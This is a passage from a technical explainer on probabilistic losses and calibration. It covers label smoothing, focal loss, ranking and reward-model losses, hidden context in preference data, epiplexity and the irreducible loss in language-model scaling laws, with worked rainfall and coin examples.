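Deep networks may meet this condition. A few extra layers could make such an adjustment, so training has probably made it already if it lowers the loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for training that minimises squared loss plus a penalty for complexity. If adjusting the outputs adds at most λ to the penalty, it can't lower the trained model's loss by more than λ, and the miscalibration is at most √λ.

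The condition concerns the loss on new data, but training lowers the loss on the training examples. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor estimate of their loss on new pictures. Large language models train on so much text that the two losses are nearly the same.

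For cross-entropy, the theory covers adjustments to the network's scores instead of its probabilities, because a tiny miscalibration can have a huge effect on the loss. A forecaster who gives zero probability to events that happen once in 1,000 cases is off by only 0.001 but has an infinite expected loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether language models are calibrated about the meanings of their answers, although training scores only tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

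Their theory requires that a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. This is hard when the model must first work through a maths problem, and the base models were underconfident on such problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the 50 answers. Post-training on preferences between answers, which does not use a proper loss, made one model's calibration much worse, while a version fine-tuned only on example answers with cross-entropy was better calibrated.

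Among the base models that answered directly, calibration was unrelated to accuracy. Even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they were much less accurate than the large ones. Such a model can answer 20% of difficult questions correctly, assign its top answers a probability of 20%, and have no simple way to reduce its loss.

*Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of dividing the expected loss of such a model. The first separates the loss from miscalibration from a "refinement" loss, which would remain if we replaced each stated probability with the outcome's observed frequency when the model states that probability. The second separates excess loss from irreducible loss. The refinement loss is larger than the irreducible loss because it also includes the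 loss from giving the same probability to inputs whose true probabilities differ.

We can calculate both the refinement loss and the irreducible loss for the logistic regression example of Błasiok and colleagues, where the true probability is 0% for a quarter of the cases, 100% for another quarter and 50% for the rest. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated. Its log-loss is 0.693 nats, all of it refinement loss, but the irreducible loss is half that. The other half comes from cases that the model could have predicted with certainty.

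Fernandes Machado and colleagues also trained decision trees on simulated data with known probabilities. A tree with five leaves could output only five probabilities, while one with 1,908 leaves overfitted and predicted many values near 0 and 1. They recommend choosing the model whose predicted probabilities have a distribution close to that of the true ones. This criterion penalises a model that always predicts 50%, but it isn't sufficient, since a forecaster who swapped the predictions for the 10% days with those for an equal number of 90% days would still have the right distribution. For real data, where the true distribution is unknown, they have to assume one based on expert opinion.

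### Losses that shift the target

Developers often modify cross-entropy, and some modifications change which probabilities are best. Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with a mixture. With m categories and a smoothing factor ε, the target for a true probability q becomes

(1 − ε) × q + ε/m.

With two categories and ε = 0.1, an outcome that is certain has a target of 0.95. For the four rainfall categories, the best prediction for B is 92.5% for 3 mm and 2.5% for each of the other amounts. This prediction has an entropy of 0.349 nats, although the rainfall after B involves no chance. Anyone who knows ε can recover the true probabilities from a perfectly trained model by reversing the formula, but someone who reads the output as the true probabilities will see uncertainty that the developer added.

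How strongly smoothing affects a model depends on the loss. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 categories and one certain outcome. If the model gives that outcome a probability of 100% despite the smoothing, its cross-entropy is infinite, but its Brier loss is only about 0.01 above the minimum. To make smoothing work with the Brier loss, they added a logarithmic penalty for probabilities below ε/m. This raised the average translation score on ten language pairs from 33.8 to 34.5.

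Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of what happened and γ is a positive number. This reduces the weight of examples that the model already predicts well. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, mention it among the alternatives to cross-entropy, but mainly study others, including the simple loss 1 − p. The table shows the best prediction for an event under each loss:

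| True probability | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 68% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 69% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Focal loss makes a model underestimate the probability of likely events, unless they are certain. The loss 1 − p has the opposite effect. A model minimizes it by assigning 100% probability to the most likely outcome, so a perfectly trained model would show no uncertainty except when the most likely outcomes are exactly tied.

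That loss can still improve a model's answers. The slope of 1 − p is the slope of cross-entropy multiplied by p, so tokens that the model gives a low probability have little influence on training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions, and its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 22.7% with cross-entropy and 36.5% with 1 − p. Cross-entropy reached 38.2% when they left out all tokens with a probability below 20%, which suggests that those tokens were the main problem.

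The model already gave the tokens in these solutions an average probability of 0.81 before fine-tuning, so many of the improbable ones may have been errors or arbitrary choices of wording. On medical questions, where the average was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally well. Cross-entropy was clearly better on puzzles with letters drawn in text characters, where the average was about 0.01 and the improbable tokens contained what the model still had to learn.

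## Ranking losses: the order is learned and the level is ignored

A search engine has to put results in order but doesn't need their probabilities, so developers often train it with a ranking loss. The model gives each item, such as a page or product, a score that can be any number, and the loss depends on how the scores of items for the same query compare.

### Three losses and what they leave free

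The simplest ranking losses compare two items at a time. Suppose the item with score s₁ should come before the item with score s₂, and let d = s₁ − s₂ be the margin. The pairwise logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)). This is the cross-entropy loss for predicting that the first item comes first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is lowest when d equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 for a 70% chance.

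The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − d), so it is zero once the margin d reaches 1. If the first item wins more than half the time but not always, the expected loss falls until d = 1 and rises after that. The best margin is therefore 1 whether the first item wins 51% or 99% of the time, so the model learns which item usually wins but not how often.

A listwise loss treats all the items for a query together. The most common one applies softmax to the scores, which gives each item a share of the total, and then takes the cross-entropy with the items that users clicked. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) shows that this loss is lowest when each item's share equals its chance of a click divided by the sum of the chances for the whole list. Two results with click chances of 20% and 10% should therefore have the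 same shares, two thirds and one third, as two results with chances of 2% and 1%.

Adding a constant k to every score for one query changes none of these losses. Each margin becomes (s₁ + k) − (s₂ + k), which is still s₁ − s₂, so both pairwise losses stay the same. In the softmax, every term e^s is multiplied by e^k, which cancels. Fitting the data therefore does not determine the overall level of a query's scores, and k can differ between queries. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) calls such losses translation-invariant and shows that most of the effective ranking losses have this property.

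A score of 5 can mean an excellent result for one query and a useless one for another. The level of the scores depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting parameters, and Bai and colleagues warn that the scores may drift without limit as training continues.

### Comparing A, B and C

We can treat A, B and C as three items for one query. To compare two of them, we draw an amount of rain for each, and the item with the larger amount wins.

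| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Tie | Log-odds without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.85 |
| B against C | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.85 |
| C against A | 30% | 21% | 49% | 0.36 |

B ranks first, although C's average of 6 mm is twice B's. Replacing C's 20 mm with 1,000 mm would not change any entry in the table.

No set of scores gives exactly these log-odds. The first two rows require A and C to have the same score, but the third requires C's score to be 0.36 higher than A's. If the training data contain the same number of decided comparisons for each pair, the best scores under the logistic loss are 0 for A, 0.25 for C and 0.98 for B. With these scores, the model predicts that B beats A 73% of the time (the true figure is 70%), that B beats C 67% of the time (70%), and that C beats A 56% of the time (59%).

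Training stops there because the errors for each item cancel. A beats B 2.6 percentage points more often than the model predicts, and beats C 2.6 points less often. The misfit adds only 0.0016 nats to an irreducible loss of about 0.63, so it looks like slightly more randomness in the comparisons. The hinge loss is cruder. It scores A and C equally, both exactly 1 below B, even though C wins most of its decided comparisons with A.

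*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) splits any such set of log-odds into score differences and a circular part. Here the circular part is only 0.12 for each pair. When the circular part is large, one item may usually beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first, as happens in some records of dominance among animals. A Bradley–Terry model trained on such data approaches the closest fit that a single set of scores allows.

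The example so far leaves out ties. Some chatbot rankings count a tie as half a win for each side, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains. Doing so here would reduce C's log-odds over A to 0.18. Other models give ties their own probability, which rises as the scores get closer. But the score difference isn't enough to predict ties here. It is zero both for two items that are always 3, which tie every time, and for two separate items like A, which tie only 58% of the time.

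### Restoring the level in search and advertising

An advertising system may combine the chance of a click with the advertiser's bid, or drop adverts below a quality threshold. Both uses depend on the values of the predictions as well as their order. Bai and colleagues tested both the ranking and the probabilities implied by the scores on several public datasets, including almost 30,000 Yahoo search queries. They measured ranking quality by NDCG, which is at most 1 and gives more credit for relevant results near the top, and the quality of the probabilities by log-loss.

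| Training loss | NDCG | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss only | 0.685 | 0.430 |
| Softmax ranking loss only | 0.699 | 16.0 |
| Softmax, then rescaled | 0.699 | 0.504 |
| Log-loss plus softmax | 0.701 | 0.463 |
| Log-loss plus compatible ranking loss | 0.705 | 0.419 |

About 78% of the results in this dataset count as relevant, so predicting 78% every time would give a log-loss of about 0.53. The model trained with the ranking loss alone had a log-loss 30 times higher. Rescaling all its scores with one curve afterwards brought the log-loss only slightly below 0.53, probably because a single curve can't restore a different level for each query.

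*Hierarchical Group-wise Ranking Framework for Recommendation Models* (2025) credits Twitter with being the first to combine log-loss and a ranking loss, for click predictions in its timeline. Bai and colleagues point out that the two losses have conflicting targets when simply added together. For two results with click chances of 50% and 10%, log-loss is lowest when the scores equal the log-odds, which differ by 2.2. The softmax loss is lowest when the scores differ by the log of the ratio of the chances, ln 5 ≈ 1.6. Their compatible version first converts each score to a probability, then calculates each result's share of the total probability, so the true probabilities minimise both losses. In a live test on YouTube, this version raised the click rate in search by 0.66% and reduced abandoned searches by 0.31%.

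Another approach leaves the ranking model unchanged and adds the level afterwards. *MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) did this for the online marketplace Allegro, using data from 200 million search listings. A small second network predicts the chance of a click from the ranking score and information about the query, such as the search phrase and the user's device. The score is its only information about the individual items, and a penalty in training makes the prediction rise with the score, so the order within a listing stays the same.

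The average calibration error was 0.0021, compared with 0.0277 for a single rescaling curve and at least 0.0376 for the compatible loss of Bai and colleagues. That loss still separated clicked from unclicked items somewhat better overall, with an AUROC of up to 0.650 against 0.635.

A correct level can be lost later in the same system. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, studied a model at Microsoft that predicts whether an advert is relevant. Its average calibration error was 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points when it produced its scores, but 7.8 to 8.1 points among the adverts that reached the auction. The filters before the auction had kept adverts that were less relevant than others with the same score. Recalibrating on the surviving adverts cut the error by 60% in one region and 71% in another. The system then showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer adverts in the two regions,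 users clicked on them slightly more often, and revenue did not change significantly.

### Reward models

Chatbot developers use the pairwise logistic loss to train reward models. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give the chosen response a higher score, called its reward, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the data constrain only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the reward is not an absolute measurement.

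Those differences reflect how reliably raters choose one response over the other, which may not match how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares two pairs of responses, where the worse response has an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. Raters would choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, so the reward model would learn the same large margin for each.

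If a preference dataset records only the majority's choice, a 51% preference and a 99% preference have the same label. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) attributes this problem to the Bradley–Terry loss, but the loss can distinguish the two when the data include every vote, because the margins that minimize it are then 0.04 and 4.6.

A margin of zero means that each response has a 50% chance of winning. This is the right prediction for two excellent responses, for two useless ones, and for a pair on which raters are strongly and evenly divided. A model that has learned nothing about either response may also give them equal rewards. Because the model gives only one number per response, equal rewards can't distinguish this case from one where it has learned that the two are equally good.

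Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, lets voters choose a tie or say that both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024. Voters chose a tie in 18.7% of them and said that both answers were bad in 17.0%. If we count each of these votes as half a win for each chatbot, we can no longer tell the two kinds of vote apart.

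Their results also show why developers prefer comparisons to absolute ratings. Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Apparently people's standards rose as chatbots improved, which affected their absolute judgements but not their comparisons.

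*Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for generated video, reports that the ordinary loss often leads to sizeable reward margins between tied videos, and that including ties in the loss keeps those margins near zero. Equal rewards still don't show whether both videos are good or both are bad.

### When raters disagree

Raters may choose differently because they have different needs, but a reward model normally has no information about who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context", a term that covers anything that affects the choices but isn't in the model's input.

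In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. High-income users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the others. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and that mentioning the grant is worth −1 to each of them and +20 to everyone else. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 on average. But 80% of the choices favour leaving it out, so the learned reward for leaving it out is 1.39 higher. The data would look the same if every user slightly preferred to leave it out and a fifth of the choices were mistakes, so the model treats a disagreement between two groups as random error.

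Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and all pairs equally common, the loss ranks responses in such data by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. As in the rain example, training stops when the errors cancel, so each response's predicted chances of beating the others have the same total as its actual win rates against them. The predicted total rises with the reward, so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher reward. The averages for B, C and A are 0.70, 0.44 and 0.36, and their scores are in the same order.

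Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as their average values if the variation due to hidden context is independent between responses and has the same well-behaved distribution for each. But they show that, in general, no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The average isn't automatically the better rule, because it gives full weight to the most extreme preferences, which they caution could be dangerous.

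Part of the difficulty comes from combining choices from different people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that if a single user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, many repeated comparisons reveal how much that user values each response, up to a constant. This doesn't work in general when the data contain only one or a few choices from each of many unidentified users. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the same choices can result from many combinations of how good the responses are, how attentive raters are and which response they favour by default. A larger model or more comparisons of the same kind can't separate these explanations.

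### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model should predict a distribution of rewards for each response. In one version, it predicts a mean r and a standard deviation s, and the first response wins with probability

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. They tested this on comparisons collected by Anthropic, half of which raters had judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in reward when the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness data, but 53% when it trained on both. The model had not been told that there were two criteria.

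Another test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. For a model that predicted probabilities for a list of possible rewards, the rate was 32% when answers were scored by their average predicted reward and 13% when they were scored by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution. Using a low percentile penalises responses that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with the 1st percentile, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

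But comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that doubling every mean and every standard deviation doesn't change the formula's result, and neither does adding a constant to every mean. They add two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2.

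With labels from a DeepSeek language model, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 71.7% for an ordinary reward model to 80.4% for the new one, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.209 to 0.167. Both models were trained on MultiPref, a dataset that keeps the votes of several raters. On a second benchmark, the new model was slightly less accurate, at 58.2% against 59.3%. Some of the gain may come from information about answer quality in the DeepSeek labels rather than from the thresholds. When Fang and colleagues used the rewards to choose the best of several responses, a low quantile of the reward led to better choices than a high one.

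A mean and a spread can't show whether raters form two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that raters' disagreements are often clustered or polarised, and that its predicted distributions are more likely to have several peaks when raters disagree more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each of several quality levels, which allows for more than one peak. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) obtains a distribution from quantiles and uses it to make training more cautious about low rewards.

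These distributions represent disagreement between raters, whereas *RewardUQ* (2026) deals with epistemic uncertainty. One common method trains several small networks on top of the same language model and measures how much their rewards differ. But each network could add its own constant to all the rewards for a prompt without changing its ranking loss, and the networks would seem to disagree even if they predicted identical preferences. The training loss in *RewardUQ* therefore includes a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero. This makes the networks easier to compare, but it pulls a pair of excellent responses and a pair of useless ones towards the same level. Across the methods *RewardUQ* compared, the size of the language model and its earlier training affected the results most.

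## Patterns a model cannot see or compute also count as noise

Even a perfectly trained model can only use the inputs it receives. In the running example, 10 mm of rain follows input A 30% of the time. Suppose a barometer is falling on a quarter of A's days, and it rains on 60% of those days and on 20% of the others. The overall chance of rain is still 30%. The table shows A's irreducible loss with and without the barometer reading:

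| Loss | Without the reading | With the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 21 | 18 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Pinball, τ = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.611 | 0.544 |

An extra input can't raise the irreducible loss, because the model can still make the same predictions as before. It lowers the loss only if it changes the best prediction. Under squared loss, the best prediction becomes 6 mm when the barometer is falling and 2 mm otherwise. Under pinball loss at τ = 0.9, the best prediction is 10 mm whether or not the barometer is falling, so the reading doesn't lower the loss.

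### Information lost between input and output

A model can also receive useful information and fail to pass it on. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide the expected value of any proper loss into three parts:

expected loss = miscalibration + grouping loss + remaining uncertainty.

The last two parts make up the refinement loss described earlier. Grouping loss occurs when the model gives the same probability to inputs whose true probabilities differ. The remaining uncertainty is the irreducible loss for someone who knows all the model's inputs.

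In a slightly altered version of their example, an event has a 90% chance after one input and a 10% chance after another, equally common input. The model states 60% for both. If the loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, its expected value is 0.26:

| Part | Amount | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.01 | Stating 50% instead of 60% |
| Grouping loss | 0.16 | Stating 90% for one input and 10% for the other |
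| Remaining uncertainty | 0.09 | New inputs that determine the outcome |

Recalibration changes every 60% forecast in the same way, so it can remove only the 0.01. Someone who saw only the model's output would attribute the other 0.25 to chance, although most of it comes from the model ignoring a difference between the inputs.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also split the remaining uncertainty in two, using a variable that nobody has recorded. The variable would explain one part, and the other would remain even if we knew the variable's value. If the variable fully determined the event, the whole 0.09 would belong to the first part. We can't tell from the recorded data whether such a variable exists.

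Even the grouping loss is hard to measure on real data, because it depends on the true probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating them with a large reference model. But if the reference model misses a pattern too, the estimate will count that pattern as remaining uncertainty.

### Patterns that take too much computation

Sometimes a model has all the information it needs but can't work out the answer. A cryptographic generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of, say, 128 bits into a string of a million bits. The seed determines the whole string, but if the generator is secure, no practical program without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. A model trained on the string with cross-entropy would have a loss of about 0.693 nats per bit, the same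 as for fair coin tosses.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose two measures that take limited computation into account. They consider every program P that gives probabilities for the data X and runs within a time limit T. The total number of bits needed to describe the data with such a program is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is its expected cross-entropy in bits. For the program with the lowest total, the second term is the time-bounded entropy and the length |P| is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random within the time limit, and epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn.

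For example, take a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A program that gives heads a probability of 50% needs a million bits to encode the results. A program that stores the 70% probability is a few bits longer but needs only about 881,000 bits for the results, so its total is smaller. The time-bounded entropy is high and the epiplexity is tiny.

The output of a secure generator looks much the same. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for programs limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the string and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. Its Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits in our example, because Shannon entropy doesn't depend on the work needed to find the seed.

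Nobody can search all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of different sizes and look for the lowest total. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity takes the network's loss on each training example when it is first used, subtracts the final network's loss on that example, and sums the differences. This sum is the area between the training curve and the final loss. For pure noise the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases. The area is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

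The more rigorous estimate trains a "student" network on examples generated by a "teacher" network and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them at each step. This takes two to ten times as long as the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate typically gives a value several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

### Three rules and some hidden cells

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its current state and the states of its two neighbours. Language models received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row completely determines the answer, so the irreducible loss is zero for any predictor with enough computing power.

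Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the answer. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the time-bounded entropy was at its maximum. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are deterministic and equally short, but only rule 30 looked like pure noise.

Another experiment combined limited computation with missing inputs. It ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the model. With h cells hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows, and the model's loss on the whole final row eventually settled at h bits, so hiding five cells made 5 bits irreducible. But the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. If training had stopped early, the loss would have been higher, and we couldn't have told from its value alone how much came from the hidden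 cells and how much from unfinished learning.

More computation can also simplify the structure a model learns. In another test with rule 54, some models predicted intermediate rows before the answer. Above a certain amount of computation, these models suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. Their estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply. With less computation, models had to learn a more complicated set of shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops in epiplexity to be unusual for natural data.

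### How useful is epiplexity?

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their simpler estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither estimate naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and could guide training batch by batch. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that epiplexity describes how much structure is available in principle, whatever the learning process. That paper instead studies what it takes to learn that structure.

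The main open question is whether models trained on high-epiplexity data do better on new tasks. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call this hypothesis "largely untested". They trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between estimated epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks, but this is weak evidence because it rests on only five data points.

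Finzi and colleagues trained some chess models to predict a game's moves from its final position, and others to predict the final position from the moves. The first group learned more structure. After fine-tuning, that group was clearly better at judging who was ahead but no better at chess puzzles, so a dataset can be rich in structure that is irrelevant to a particular task.

### Limited models, data and training

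A model may also fail to learn a pattern that is well within reach of other models. Alamri and colleagues use a standard division of excess loss that adds imperfect training to the two sources described earlier:

| Error | Cause | What may reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The model family doesn't contain the true probabilities | A richer family |
| Estimation | There are too few examples to find the family's best model | More data |
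| Optimisation | Training hasn't found the model that best fits the examples | More or better training |

The logistic curve that smoothed over the steps in the true probabilities had an approximation error. The network that still hadn't fitted a sine curve after ten million updates had an optimisation error. More data would not have removed either error, so both would count as aleatoric if we defined aleatoric uncertainty as whatever more data can't remove. Alamri and colleagues argue that we can call uncertainty reducible only if we say which resource would reduce it.

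They show this on a simulated problem with two outcomes and known probabilities. With 20,000 training examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were too uncertain, and more data would not have helped. The extra uncertainty disappeared as the networks became wider. With only 200 examples, wide networks became overconfident, and networks of intermediate width gave predictions closest to the true probabilities.

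More data can increase a model's uncertainty. The networks trained on few examples were overconfident, so predictions became less certain and more accurate as the training set grew. This result fits poorly with the common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more data. Alamri and colleagues therefore track how far the predictions are from the truth as well as how uncertain they are. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a prediction of 30% is badly wrong even though it has exactly the right amount of uncertainty, 0.611 nats.

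### The "irreducible loss" of language models

Nobody knows the true probabilities of text, but researchers often quote an estimate of its irreducible loss. It comes from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's cross-entropy falls as the model and its training data grow:

L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. The constant E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite.

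Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and chose the five constants that best fit the losses. Their value for E was 1.69 nats per token, which they interpreted as the entropy of natural text.

No model in the study had a loss that low. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.92 for the main model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. E is therefore an extrapolation, and it is sensitive to small errors in the measured losses. For an extremely large model, the formula gives losses of 2.271, 1.992 and 1.846 after 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion tokens. Each drop is about half the one before, and if that pattern continues, the loss approaches 1.69. If the last loss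 were 0.01 higher, the same calculation would give 1.73, which is 0.04 higher.

The published estimate has changed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from one of the original paper's figures and refitted the same formula. Without any new training runs, they obtained about 1.82 nats, 0.13 higher than the original estimate.

The constant also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If tokens are half as long, the same text has twice as many, so the same total loss is half as large per token. In the scaling laws that Finzi and colleagues collected for pictures, the fitted constant ranges from 2.30 to 4.23 nats per token, depending on the resolution and on whether a token is a single pixel or a code for part of the picture.

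Different text has different constants too, since computer code and chat messages are not equally predictable. The formula also describes one family of models, trained in one way. Even much larger models of that family won't learn to predict an encrypted message on a web page, so the message's apparent randomness will be part of E. Similarly, a scaling law fitted to the 48-step results for rule 30 would give a constant of about one bit per cell, although the true conditional entropy is zero.

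Data can be much harder for a model to predict in one order than in another, even though the entropy of a pair of items is the same whichever comes first. When Finzi and colleagues used eight steps of rule 30, models given the starting row first reached the theoretical minimum loss, but models given the final row first did not. Language models also have a lower loss on English text read forwards than backwards. If that gap persisted at every scale, E would differ between the two directions for the same text.

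Finzi and colleagues also use scaling laws to estimate epiplexity for datasets too large to test directly. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computation, their formula gives about 62 billion nats, or 11 gigabytes, of learnable structure. The time-bounded entropy is about 1.85 trillion nats, roughly 30 times as much. Most of that is E multiplied by the number of tokens, so the estimate of the text's randomness depends on the same extrapolation.

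### Choosing training data by excess loss

A high loss on a training example may mean that the model still has something to learn from it, or that the example is mostly noise. To tell these cases apart, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues first train a reference model on separate data in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (2022). They then train the main model on the examples where its loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. On a large set of clothing photographs from the web, many with wrong labels, this took 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and led to a final accuracy 2% higher.

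The reference model's loss serves as an estimate of the irreducible loss. The table shows some made-up cases in which this works and some in which it fails:

| Example | Main model's loss | Reference model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern both models know | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A coin toss | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A pattern only the reference model knows | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| A pattern neither model knows | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
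| A coin toss the reference model has memorised | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

The method handles the first three cases correctly. In the fourth, it treats a learnable pattern as noise because the reference model hasn't learned the pattern either. This is a particular risk if the reference model is smaller than the main one. In the last case, the method treats noise as learnable. Training the reference model on separate data makes this less likely, but duplicates can still cause it.

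The difference in loss between the two models is also unreliable for single examples. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and the reference model predicts 30% while the main model predicts 50%. The main model's loss is 0.34 nats higher than the reference model's on a dry day, but 0.51 nats lower on a wet day. Only the average difference over many days, 0.08 nats, reflects what the main model has left to learn. Choosing training examples by their individual differences would favour dry days and could push the main model's forecast below 30%.

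Su and colleagues avoid both the reference model and single examples. Their method, EpiSelect, fits a scaling law to each kind of text during training and favours the kinds that should add most to the estimated epiplexity. If the kinds of text don't help with one another, the priority of each is

α × (L − E),

where L is its predicted loss and α and E are the constants of its own scaling law. This makes the fitted constant important. If the loss is 3.00 and the true floor is 2.95, a fitted floor of 2.85 triples the apparent amount left to learn.

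The gains from EpiSelect so far are small. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks was 42.2% without selection, 42.8% with ADO (an earlier method that also uses scaling laws), and 43.3% with EpiSelect. For models a tenth of that size, accuracy was 39.4% with ADO and 39.5% with EpiSelect. Su and colleagues ran these tests on a balanced collection of texts because the Pile, a popular alternative, had proved uninformative. A model trained only on the Pile's largest part, ordinary web pages, did better than one trained on a mixture chosen by ADO.

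## Why one label per input cannot separate chance from ignorance

Suppose we know that one coin is fair but know nothing about the bias of another, so that every chance of heads from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. The best forecast for a single toss of either coin is 50% heads. This forecast reflects only chance for the fair coin, but it also reflects ignorance for the other, which might land heads almost every time. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) note that critics often object to representing complete ignorance with equal probabilities because the forecast is the same whether we know nothing or know that the outcomes are equally likely.

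### What a second toss adds

The forecasts differ once we toss each coin twice. If the chance of heads is p, the chance of two heads is p², which is 1/4 for the fair coin. For the unknown coin, it is the average of p² over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/3.

| Result of two tosses | Fair coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
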